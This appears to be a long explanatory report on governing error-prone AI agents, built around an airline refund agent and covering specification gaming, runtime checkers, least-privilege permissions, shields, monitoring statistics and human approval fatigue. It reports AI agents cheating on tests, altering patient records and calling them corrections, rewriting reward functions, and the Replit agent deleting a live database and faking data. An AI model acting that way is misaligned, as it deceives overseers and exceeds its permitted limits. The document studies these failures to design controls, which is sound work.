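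Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *SpecBench*. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system, with visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

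Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores to reward hacking, which probably overstates how much of it occurred. An agent that writes code to recognise the visible tests will fail the hidden ones, but so will an honest agent that can't make the parts of a large program work together. Distinguishing gaming from error takes more evidence than a score. The result still counts against relying on limited competence, because the weaker agents' visible scores were almost as good as the stronger agents'. A principal who saw only those scores would trust both about equally.

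Agents often need little skill to game a specification. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately built eight settings in which the exploit was easy. In one, a customer service agent had to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and could improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most and the Claude models least. In some cases limited ability prevented gaming, because models without reasoning training made too little progress on a complicated task to reach the exploit.

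An agent's limited competence can also hide a loophole in a rule. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models in simple grid games earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on a hidden safety objective, and that some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding. If an airline's agent leaves a loophole alone only because it doesn't understand the scoring, a better model could start exploiting it after an upgrade.

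### How cheating distorts a measure of ability

Gaming also makes it harder to know how competent an agent is. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

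| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had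 to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

A refund agent's closure rate has the same weakness. If the airline counts every closed ticket as a success, it may give the agent wider discretion based on an ability the agent lacks.

### When a target conflicts with a rule

A principal can state a constraint explicitly and still undermine it by setting a target that conflicts with it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent could reach a performance target only by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent had to invite 50 patients to a clinical trial and include only those who met the medical criteria, but only 30 patients qualified. One model altered the records of 25 others so they would pass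 the screening, and described the changes as corrections of data errors.

Across 12 models, the share of runs with intentional violations ranged from none for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Each scenario had two versions, one that required the result and one that presented it only as desirable. Models broke the rule in both versions 109 times, only in the required version 50 times, and only in the desirable version 30 times. Avoiding direct orders to hit a target would therefore not have prevented most of the violations.

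The violation rate did not consistently rise or fall with ability. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the newer model had a lower rate in five and a higher rate in four. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. OpenAI's larger open model had a higher rate than its smaller one, while the larger of two Qwen models had a lower rate. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, every model recognised at least 61% of them as unethical.

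Llama 4 Maverick, an older and less competent model, broke rules on purpose less often than GPT-5.5 but did careless work far more often. It had intentional violations in 16% of runs, against 21% for GPT-5.5, yet its average severity was 1.68 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 0.71 for GPT-5.5. Even if all of Llama's intentional violations had received the maximum score, its other runs must have averaged at least 1.0, which is in the part of the scale that covers negligent or self-corrected conduct. GPT-5.5's other runs can have averaged no more than 0.1.

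Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in practice. The scenarios are artificial, and other language models scored the runs without human verification. Results also varied with the setting. The same models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, although the work was almost the same.

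### An accident that training rewards

A weak agent can find a loophole by accident, and training can then reinforce its use. If a shortcut turns up once in 10,000 attempts, 100,000 training attempts will contain about ten examples of it.

Suppose a developer collects a refund agent's attempts, keeps those that ended in a closed ticket, and trains the next version to imitate them. Let \(p\) be the share of attempts in which the agent closes the ticket without resolving it, which always counts as a closure. Let \(h\) be the probability that an honest attempt ends in a closure. After one round, the new share \(p'\) satisfies

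\[
\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.
\]

An agent might at first take a shortcut in 1% of its attempts. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, the odds of taking the shortcut grow by about 11% a round, and the shortcut makes up half of all attempts after 44 rounds. If honest work succeeds only 40% of the time, the odds multiply by 2.5 each round, and this takes about five rounds. The weaker agent learns the shortcut faster because its honest work is rewarded less often. Limited competence makes an agent quicker to adopt an easy loophole, although it also makes the agent slower to find a complicated one.

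An execution error can lead an agent to learn this behavior. Suppose an agent is scored on how many tickets it closes. It means to pay a refund but marks the ticket as closed without submitting the payment. The closed ticket still raises its score, and after enough training the agent closes tickets without trying to pay. A reminder to check the payment would have helped with the original error, but it helps much less once training has taught the agent to skip the payment. An agent whose model stays fixed after deployment can't learn this way, but an airline that tries several prompts and keeps the one that closes the most tickets can select for the same behavior.

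Some experiments support this account. In the video game that Pan and colleagues used, some agents learned to exploit a bug that held their plane at the start of the level. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the later model in each pair gamed specifications 32% to 170% more often. The increase was much larger in coding settings, which resemble the training tasks, than elsewhere.

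Models rewarded for gaming a score can also learn more serious forms of gaming. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1% of cases and that the artificial sequence of tasks may have no natural counterpart. But further training against gaming did not eliminate the rewriting, so a developer has reason to fix a faulty score before training on it.

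### The cycle of repair

When a rule is revised to stop gaming, the agent may find a way to game the new version. The airline finds that its agent closes unresolved tickets, so it counts a ticket only if the passenger doesn't reopen it within a week. The agent then does well by giving vouchers to anyone who might complain. When the airline limits the vouchers, the agent begins sending difficult cases to supervisors, who close them. Limiting escalation would stop that, but it would also discourage an unreliable agent from asking for help when it needs it.

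Every repair also adds to what the agent must follow, and compliance with each rule tends to fall as the list grows. Suppose a gap arises in a share \(r\) of cases and costs \(H\) each time, and the agent follows the new rule with probability \(p\). The rule lowers compliance with each of \(n\) other applicable rules by \(d\), and each extra lapse costs \(c\). The repair pays if

\[
p\,r\,H>n\,d\,c.
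\]

For example, suppose a gap in the rules costs $150 in 1% of cases, and the agent follows a new rule that closes it 90% of the time. The rule saves $1.35 per case. If adding it lowers compliance with 12 other applicable rules by 0.2 percentage points each, and each lapse costs $40, the added errors cost $0.96 per case, so the rule is worth adding. With 40 other applicable rules, the added errors would cost $3.20 per case, and the gap would have to arise in about 2.4% of cases to justify the rule. A long handbook should therefore leave gaps open when they are rare and cost little.

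The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't move on to another loophole, and some models are more likely to do so than others. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating on one set of impossible tasks and found that changing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating across four methods. Making the tests read-only was therefore more effective against Claude Opus 4.1 than against models with other methods available. Closing a loophole helps most when the agent has one main way of gaming the measure and the principal can block it completely.

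When there are many ways around a rule, changing the measure is more promising. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal regularly reviews the objective and includes the attributes where a small improvement is currently worth the most for the resources it uses. In the table of closures and correct refunds, an airline that had reached 9.0 for closures and 4.4 for correct refunds would switch from rewarding closures to rewarding correct refunds. The new objective replaces the old one, so the agent has no more to follow than before.

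This method guarantees improvement only if the agent changes little between reviews and wastes no resources, so that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. If the agent may waste resources, the only plan guaranteed to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. An error-prone refund agent wastes resources when it pays the wrong amount without closing any more tickets, as it sometimes does. The airline can still expect a better measure to improve results, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

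Another option is to hide the measure from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models did worse on ordinary tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised both the average success rate on ordinary tasks, from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on impossible ones, from 33% to 38%.

A principal can also change what counts as an acceptable result. On a set of simpler impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only banned changes to the tests, but 1% of the time when the prompt also told it to stop and explain any faulty test instead of bending the code to fit it. The stricter wording helped o3 less, which still cheated 33% of the time, and on more complex tasks it lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the models end a task by flagging it for a person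 then cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that giving models a way out reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

At the refund desk, the equivalent would be to score a justified escalation as highly as a resolved ticket. If every escalation earned full marks, an agent could do well by escalating everything, so a supervisor would have to check some of the escalated tickets to see whether the agent could have settled them itself.

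## Rules enforced by the system instead of the agent

An agent can break any rule that exists only as text in its instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using a coding agent from Replit and had told it not to alter any code. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent deleted a live database anyway and fabricated data to cover up the error. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data manually.

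Whether the agent misread the instruction, lost track of it or disregarded it, it could not have deleted the database if it had lacked permission to change it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced such a barrier, an automatic separation between development and live databases. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that this would "prevent this categorically". Replit also began work on a planning-only mode that would let users work with the agent without putting live code at risk.

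### Prevention and punishment

Researchers on multi-agent systems separated these two kinds of control long before language models existed. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to work in the 1990s on "social laws", constraints that a designer imposes on a group of software agents to rule out harmful outcomes. The field distinguishes regimentation, which makes forbidden acts impossible, from enforcement, which relies on monitoring and sanctions. It uses the term meta-governance for revising the rules when the system as a whole fails. At the refund desk, a payment system that rejects any refund larger than the fare is regimentation, and an audit followed by a penalty is enforcement.

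A penalty works only if the agent knows the rule, recognises that it applies, cares about the penalty and then carries out what it intends. A hard limit requires none of this, so it suits an agent of limited competence.

Enforcing a limit through the payment system can reduce losses far more than penalising the agent, as the meal allowance in Huber and McCarty's model shows. With an agent that prefers $60 and makes errors of up to $20, even the most effective limit enforced by penalties left the airline with an average loss of 1.14, in squared units of $10. If the payment system instead reduced every payment above $50 to the $50 that the airline wants to pay, and the agent still aimed at $60, seven in eight payments would be exactly $50 and the rest would fall between $40 and $50. The average loss would drop to about 0.02, and the agent wouldn't need to know that the limit exists.

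The airline can do this only because it knows the right amount in advance. When the right refund varies from case to case, a cap stops the largest overpayments, but the agent can still make smaller mistakes. A $500 cap would not have stopped the $420 refund that should have been $42.

### From proposed action to executed action

Runtime checking puts a program between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, such as refunding $700 on a particular booking, by naming a tool and filling in its arguments. The program compares the proposal with a policy before the action runs, then allows it, changes it, blocks it or sends it to a person. If it blocks the action, it can return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

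*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such policies. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For the airline's supervisor rule, the trigger would be any call to the refund tool. The check would be whether the refund exceeds $500 and has no approval on file, and the enforcement would be to ask a supervisor.

The language offers four ways to enforce a rule. The checker can stop the task, ask a person to inspect it, carry out a preset action or make the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination isn't a hard limit, because it returns the decision to the fallible agent. Preset actions can correct behaviour without stopping the task. In a driving simulation, for example, one rule made the car keep a greater distance when another vehicle came within ten metres.

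Wang and colleagues also tested the rules on an agent that controlled a household robot. Without the rules, the agent carried out hazardous instructions in up to 79% of tasks, depending on the type of hazard, but it carried out none when the rules were enforced. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

In a test with risky programming instructions, the rules flagged 333 programs, of which the researchers judged 58, about one in six, to be harmless. Such false alarms take up a reviewer's time if the system asks a person to decide, but finished work would be lost if the system simply blocked the program. The checks took a few milliseconds, while the programming agent took about 25 seconds per task.

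The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the benchmark's hazards, so the results give little evidence about hazards that nobody has described. They also had OpenAI's o1 write rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the test set and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some were too broad, such as a rule against harmful spills that banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Others were too narrow, such as one that protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Because the checker applies a rule the same way every time, it also repeats any mistakes in how the rule was written.

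### Narrow permissions

A principal can also list what the agent may do and block everything else. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, under which a program receives only the permissions its task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies it to individual tool calls. Its rules specify which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

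The right permissions depend on the task and on what the agent learns as it works, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose updates. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the old policy with the new one. If the new policy allows only what the old one allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Any expansion needs approval, which a person can give or the operator can automate.

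At the refund desk, the first policy might allow refunds of up to $500 on any booking. Once the agent has looked up the fare, an update could allow at most $42, and only on that booking. If the agent then typed 420 by mistake, the system would reject the payment. But if the model writing the update misread the fare rules and proposed a limit of $420, the solver would accept it because $420 is less than $500. The solver prevents the agent from gaining permissions unnoticed, but it can't check whether the new limit is correct.

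Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the first policy alone cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. With updates switched on and every expansion approved automatically, the share fell to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

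The agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before, although some models completed slightly fewer. A cruder defence that removed whole tools disrupted ordinary work more and let more attacks through, because it could not allow a tool for one purpose and forbid it for another. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and they measured resistance to attackers, not protection against the agent's own mistakes. The trials by Stettler and colleagues are more like the refund desk case. No payment above the $500 limit went through under Skilder's access control, though the tests used a simulated authorisation layer.

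### Computing safe actions with a shield

An action can obey every rule now and still make a later violation unavoidable. In reinforcement learning, a shield is a checker that allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does. To build one, the designer needs a model of what the environment can do, and works backwards from the states the agent must avoid.

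Suppose the airline tops up the refund desk's account at the end of the day, and the account must never be overdrawn before then. Each hour, the agent may make a goodwill payment of $0, $100 or $200. After that, at most one compulsory refund of $200 may fall due, which the airline must pay at once.

With one hour left, the account needs at least $200 to cover a possible compulsory refund. With two hours left it needs $400, because it must still hold $200 after the worst first hour. With \(n\) hours left, the smallest safe balance is therefore \(200n\) dollars. If the balance is \(B\), the shield allows a goodwill payment \(g\) only if

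\[
B-g-200\ge 200(n-1),\quad\text{which means}\quad g\le B-200n.
\]

| Hours left | Smallest safe balance | Goodwill payments allowed with $700 in the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $0, $100 or $200 |
| 2 | $400 | $0, $100 or $200 |
| 3 | $600 | $0 or $100 |
| 4 | $800 | None is certain to be safe |

With three hours left, the shield blocks a $200 goodwill payment even though the account holds $700, because three compulsory refunds would then overdraw the account by $100. A rule that checked only the current balance would allow the payment.

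The shield can also block payments that would probably have done no harm. If each hour independently has a one-half chance of bringing a compulsory refund, the chance that all three hours bring one is only an eighth. In the other seven-eighths of cases, the $200 payment would have done no harm if the agent made no further goodwill payments. The guarantee also depends on the designer's model. If two compulsory refunds can arrive in the same hour, the account may be overdrawn despite the shield.

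A developer can use a shield during training as well as afterwards, so that the agent can learn without making dangerous mistakes. But if blocked actions carry no penalty, training gives the agent no reason to stop proposing them, so the principal can't safely remove the shield later.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

A checker that can only stop the agent cannot enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterises exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. The monitor examines each action in turn and halts the program if the next one would break the policy. According to Basin et al.'s (2012) summary of the result, only safety properties can be enforced this way. For a policy to be enforceable, the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether the program complies, and a compliant run must contain no violation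 at any earlier point.

In formal terms, a policy \(P\) is a set of permitted runs. It is a safety property if every run \(\sigma\) outside \(P\) has a finite beginning \(\tau\) such that

\[
\tau\rho\notin P\quad\text{for every continuation }\rho.
\]

Every violation therefore happens at a definite point, after which nothing can correct it. Without such a point, a monitor that waits may never stop a bad run, and one that halts early may stop a run that would have complied.

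The rule against payments above $500 without approval is a safety property. The monitor records whether a supervisor has approved the case and, if not, halts any payment above $500. With a limit on the total paid per booking, it can also use the case's history to stop the second payment if the agent tries to avoid the rule by splitting a $900 refund into two payments of $450.

Halting the agent cannot enforce a rule that it must eventually answer every complaint. A complaint that has waited a year could still get an answer tomorrow, so the agent never breaks the rule at a definite point, and halting it would prevent it from ever replying.

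A seven-day deadline would determine when an unanswered complaint becomes a violation, but halting the agent wouldn't prevent that violation. The airline would need software that can also take action, for example by putting an unanswered complaint in a clerk's queue on the sixth day. Monitors that can add or suppress actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

The rule that the agent must treat customers fairly fails Schneider's conditions for another reason. Suppose fairness means that passengers with equally good claims have the same chance of a refund, whichever of two groups they belong to. No single case can show a violation, because the rule concerns a pattern across many cases. The airline could enforce a narrower rule, such as equal payments for the same fare and delay, and compare refunds across the two groups afterward. A monitor cannot check for fairness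 if nobody has defined it.

### Checkers that read the conversation

A monitor can enforce even a safety property only if it receives the relevant facts. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, depended on the conversation or on earlier look-ups. For example, the customer must explicitly agree before the agent changes a booking. The tool call is the same whether or not the customer has agreed, so a checker that reads only the call can't detect a violation.

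Kang and colleagues express this limit mathematically. Let \(A\) be the proposed call, \(H\) the history before it and \(p(H,A)\) the probability that the call complies with the policy. If a checker sees only \(A\) and estimates this probability, its expected squared error is at least

\[
E[p(1-p)]+E[\operatorname{Var}(p\mid A)].
\]

The first term would remain even if the checker saw the full history, while the second comes from ignoring it. If half of a set of identical calls follow a clear "yes" from the customer and the other half don't, \(p\) is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. The checker then does no better than one that gives every call a 50% chance of complying.

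PolicyGuard therefore uses a second language model as the checker. Before the agent changes any record, this model reads the conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for the tool being called. It then either allows the call or blocks it and sends the agent feedback on what is missing. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an existing system that runs fixed code on the arguments of each call. They ran each agent four times on each of 50 airline tasks. The agent had to refuse a forbidden request in 24 of the tasks and make a legitimate change in the other 26.

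| Agent | Tasks right all four times: no checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Legitimate changes right all four times, of 26: no checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 32% | 36% | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The checker was always the same model as the agent, so the gains did not come from a more capable supervisor. They came mostly from refusals. With PolicyGuard, each of the three larger models handled all 24 forbidden requests correctly on every attempt. A checker can stop a wrong action, but the agent still has to find the right one. The weakest agent, which gained the most (16 percentage points), still made only two of the 26 legitimate changes reliably.

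A separate checker also did better than self-review. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist, its score rose by 4 points, compared with 12 with the separate checker. The evidence outside the airline tasks is weak, as PolicyGuard added only one reliably completed task out of 114 in each of the retail and telecom tests.

ToolGuard's fixed checks reduced the number of legitimate changes Claude Sonnet 4.6 made reliably from 13 to five. In tasks that called for a legitimate change, ToolGuard blocked 74% to 79% of the three larger models' attempted calls, and PolicyGuard blocked 36% to 55%. Some of these blocks were justified, because an agent can skip a required step on the way to a legitimate change.

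The fixed checks may also have encouraged a form of specification gaming. With no checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a look-up before 15% of the changes it made in these tasks. The share rose to 36% with ToolGuard and fell to 4% with PolicyGuard. Kang and colleagues suggest that agents blocked by ToolGuard altered the arguments until the call passed, without doing the missing look-up.

### When the checker is wrong

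A fixed permission allows or blocks the same call every time, whatever the customer says, but a model used as a checker can misread a case just as the agent can. In one PolicyGuard trial, the checker accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, although the balance was too low. In another, it approved a booking on a flight that did not exist. Fixed checks in the airline's simulated database rejected both calls.

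The checker also blocked valid actions. One customer replied, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the checker rejected this because it wasn't the single word "yes". Gemini 2.5 Pro completed that task on all four attempts without the checker but only once with it. In another task, the checker required the agent to offer insurance again after the customer had declined it, and the agent's successes fell from four to two.

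Some of this strictness came from the checklist, which another language model had written. When Kang and colleagues compared the checklist with the airline's policy, they found that it omitted one requirement and only partly covered eight others. Five of its 48 items required something the policy did not.

False claims by the customer can influence the checker too. When a simulated customer insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request, GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard handled 21 of the 24 forbidden requests correctly on all four attempts, compared with all 24 when the customer didn't make that claim. Without the checker, it did so for 18 requests with or without the claim. Checking also added 13 to 45 seconds to the average task for the three larger models and raised the cost of running them by 7% to 21%.

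Whether these errors are worth accepting depends on how often the agent itself is wrong. Suppose a checker stops 90% of wrong refunds and also blocks 10% of correct ones. If the agent gets 30% of refunds wrong, out of 1,000 the checker stops 270 wrong ones and blocks 70 correct ones. If the agent gets only 2% wrong, the same checker stops 18 wrong refunds and blocks 98 correct ones. An airline that upgrades its agent should reconsider its checker, because a checker that was worth using with a weak agent can do more harm than good with a better one.

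## Monitoring, and what a violation reveals

Hard limits and checkers let some mistakes through, and someone has to find these by inspection. The detection rate is the share of cases a reviewer examines multiplied by the share of violations in them that the reviewer recognises. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of transcripts and recognises 60% of the violations in them therefore detects about 3% of all violations. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and breaks the rules in 2% of them, it commits 100 violations in a five-day week, and the reviewer notices about three.

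The airline can also choose which cases to read. If half of all violations occur in the 5% of cases that involve a schedule change, a supervisor who reads only those cases and notices 60% of the violations in them will catch 30% of the total. But those cases don't show how often the agent goes wrong overall, so the airline also needs a random sample.

The share of violations a reviewer recognises is hard to measure, because the reviewer's notes contain only the ones they noticed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the airline plants 50 wrong refunds and the supervisor catches 30, the estimate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The estimate will be off unless the planted errors resemble those the agent makes.

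### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose the supervisor reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no violations. If the agent breaks the rules in a share \(p\) of cases, independently from case to case, the chance of \(n\) clean cases in a row is \((1-p)^n\). The highest rate that is still plausible is usually taken to be the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

\[
(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.
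\]

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten bad refunds a day at this airline. If the supervisor recognises only 60% of violations, that upper limit rises to \(3/(0.6n)\), or about 1.7%.

To support a claim that the agent complies 99.9% of the time, the airline would need a perfect reviewer to find no violations in 3,000 transcripts, or this reviewer to find none in 5,000. At 50 transcripts a day, that takes 60 or 100 days. The count starts again whenever the airline changes the model or its instructions, because the earlier transcripts are in effect from a different agent.

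### What one violation shows about the agent's aim

A violation is also evidence about whether the agent is trying to comply, but this evidence weakens as execution errors grow. In the meal allowance example, suppose the airline permits payments from $45 to $55. A willing agent aims at $50, and an unwilling one aims at $60. In units of $10 measured from $50, these targets are 0 and 1, and the permitted range is −0.5 to 0.5. Errors follow the triangular distribution in Huber and McCarty's model, with a maximum error of \(\Omega\).

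The willing agent breaks the rule when its error exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which happens with probability

\[
\left(\frac{\Omega-0.5}{\Omega}\right)^2.
\]

The unwilling agent complies only when an error between −1.5 and −0.5 happens to carry its payment into the permitted range.

| | Errors up to $10 (\(\Omega=1\)) | Errors up to $20 (\(\Omega=2\)) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing agent breaks the rule | 25% | 56% |
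| Unwilling agent breaks the rule | 87.5% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio of one violation | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Outcomes needed from each agent to tell them apart | about 3 | about 48 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a violation is if the agent is unwilling than if it is willing. Suppose the airline initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is unwilling. After one violation, it should raise that to 28% if errors reach $10, but only to 13% if they reach $20, because larger errors make a violation more likely from a willing agent and less likely from an unwilling one.

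For the last row, let \(p_w\) and \(p_u\) be the two agents' violation rates. The number of outcomes needed from each is

\[
n=\frac{1.96^2\left[p_w(1-p_w)+p_u(1-p_u)\right]}{(p_u-p_w)^2},
\]

the point at which the expected difference between the two samples equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. These numbers are minimums. With samples of this size, a test would still miss the difference about half the time, and the formula is only a rough guide when \(n\) is as small as three.

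Weak monitoring makes the comparison even slower. If reviewers recognise only 60% of violations, the comparison requires 143 outcomes from each agent instead of 48. At a review rate of 5%, each agent would have to make almost 2,900 payments to supply them.

The airline can learn much more from each payment by recording the amount as well as any violation. The two agents' average payments differ by $10 however large their errors are, so with errors of up to $20, about five payments from each agent would distinguish them as well as 48 yes-or-no results. But even a reliable average of $60 doesn't show whether the agent wants good ratings or has misread the case.

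### Systematic and scattered failure

One way to learn more from a violation is to run the same case again many times in a test copy of the system, where no money moves. The average squared error over the runs splits into two parts:

\[
\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.
\]

Bias is the distance between the agent's average payment and the right one, and variance measures how widely the payments scatter around their average. Suppose the right payment is $50. One agent always pays $60, and another pays $40 half the time and $60 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, which comes entirely from bias for the first agent and entirely from variance for the second.

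Running an agent several times on the same case corrects only errors that vary from run to run. If an agent gets 70% of refund decisions right and its mistakes are independent across runs, taking the majority decision from five runs raises its accuracy to 84%.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how language models fail. They defined error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, from 0 if its mistakes are always the same to 1 if they are entirely inconsistent. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repair and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For software repair, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

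Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. When the researchers averaged several answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't reset the world between attempts.

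Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a commentator writing as RobertM objected that the paper's measure of incoherence is only a ratio. A model that is almost always right counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that none of the results justified predictions about far more capable AI.

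In reply to RobertM's post, the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised their blog summary. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term. They still held that the link between task length and scattered errors is very robust, and that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less scattered.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what that link shows. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, in which case the link would reflect the questions rather than the models. The critique accepts the correlation, though, and that is enough reason for an airline planning its reviews to expect more scattered errors in long cases, whatever causes them.

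Scatter alone doesn't show what caused an agent's errors. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have everything it needs and still choose badly. The post proposes a test for each. At the refund desk, the airline could rerun a failed case and repeat the fare rule just before the payment. If that fixes the error, the agent had lost track of the rule. If it doesn't, the airline could prompt the agent to look up the flight record first. An error that remains after both changes suggests poor judgement. The post predicts that lost information explains most scattered errors, but this hasn't been tested there.

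### People who approve one action at a time

Many agents ask a person for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked before running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

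Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

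This decline is called approval fatigue, and it compounds automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. Both probably contributed here, but the testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

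People judge an agent's requests better when they see more of the relevant facts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
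|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
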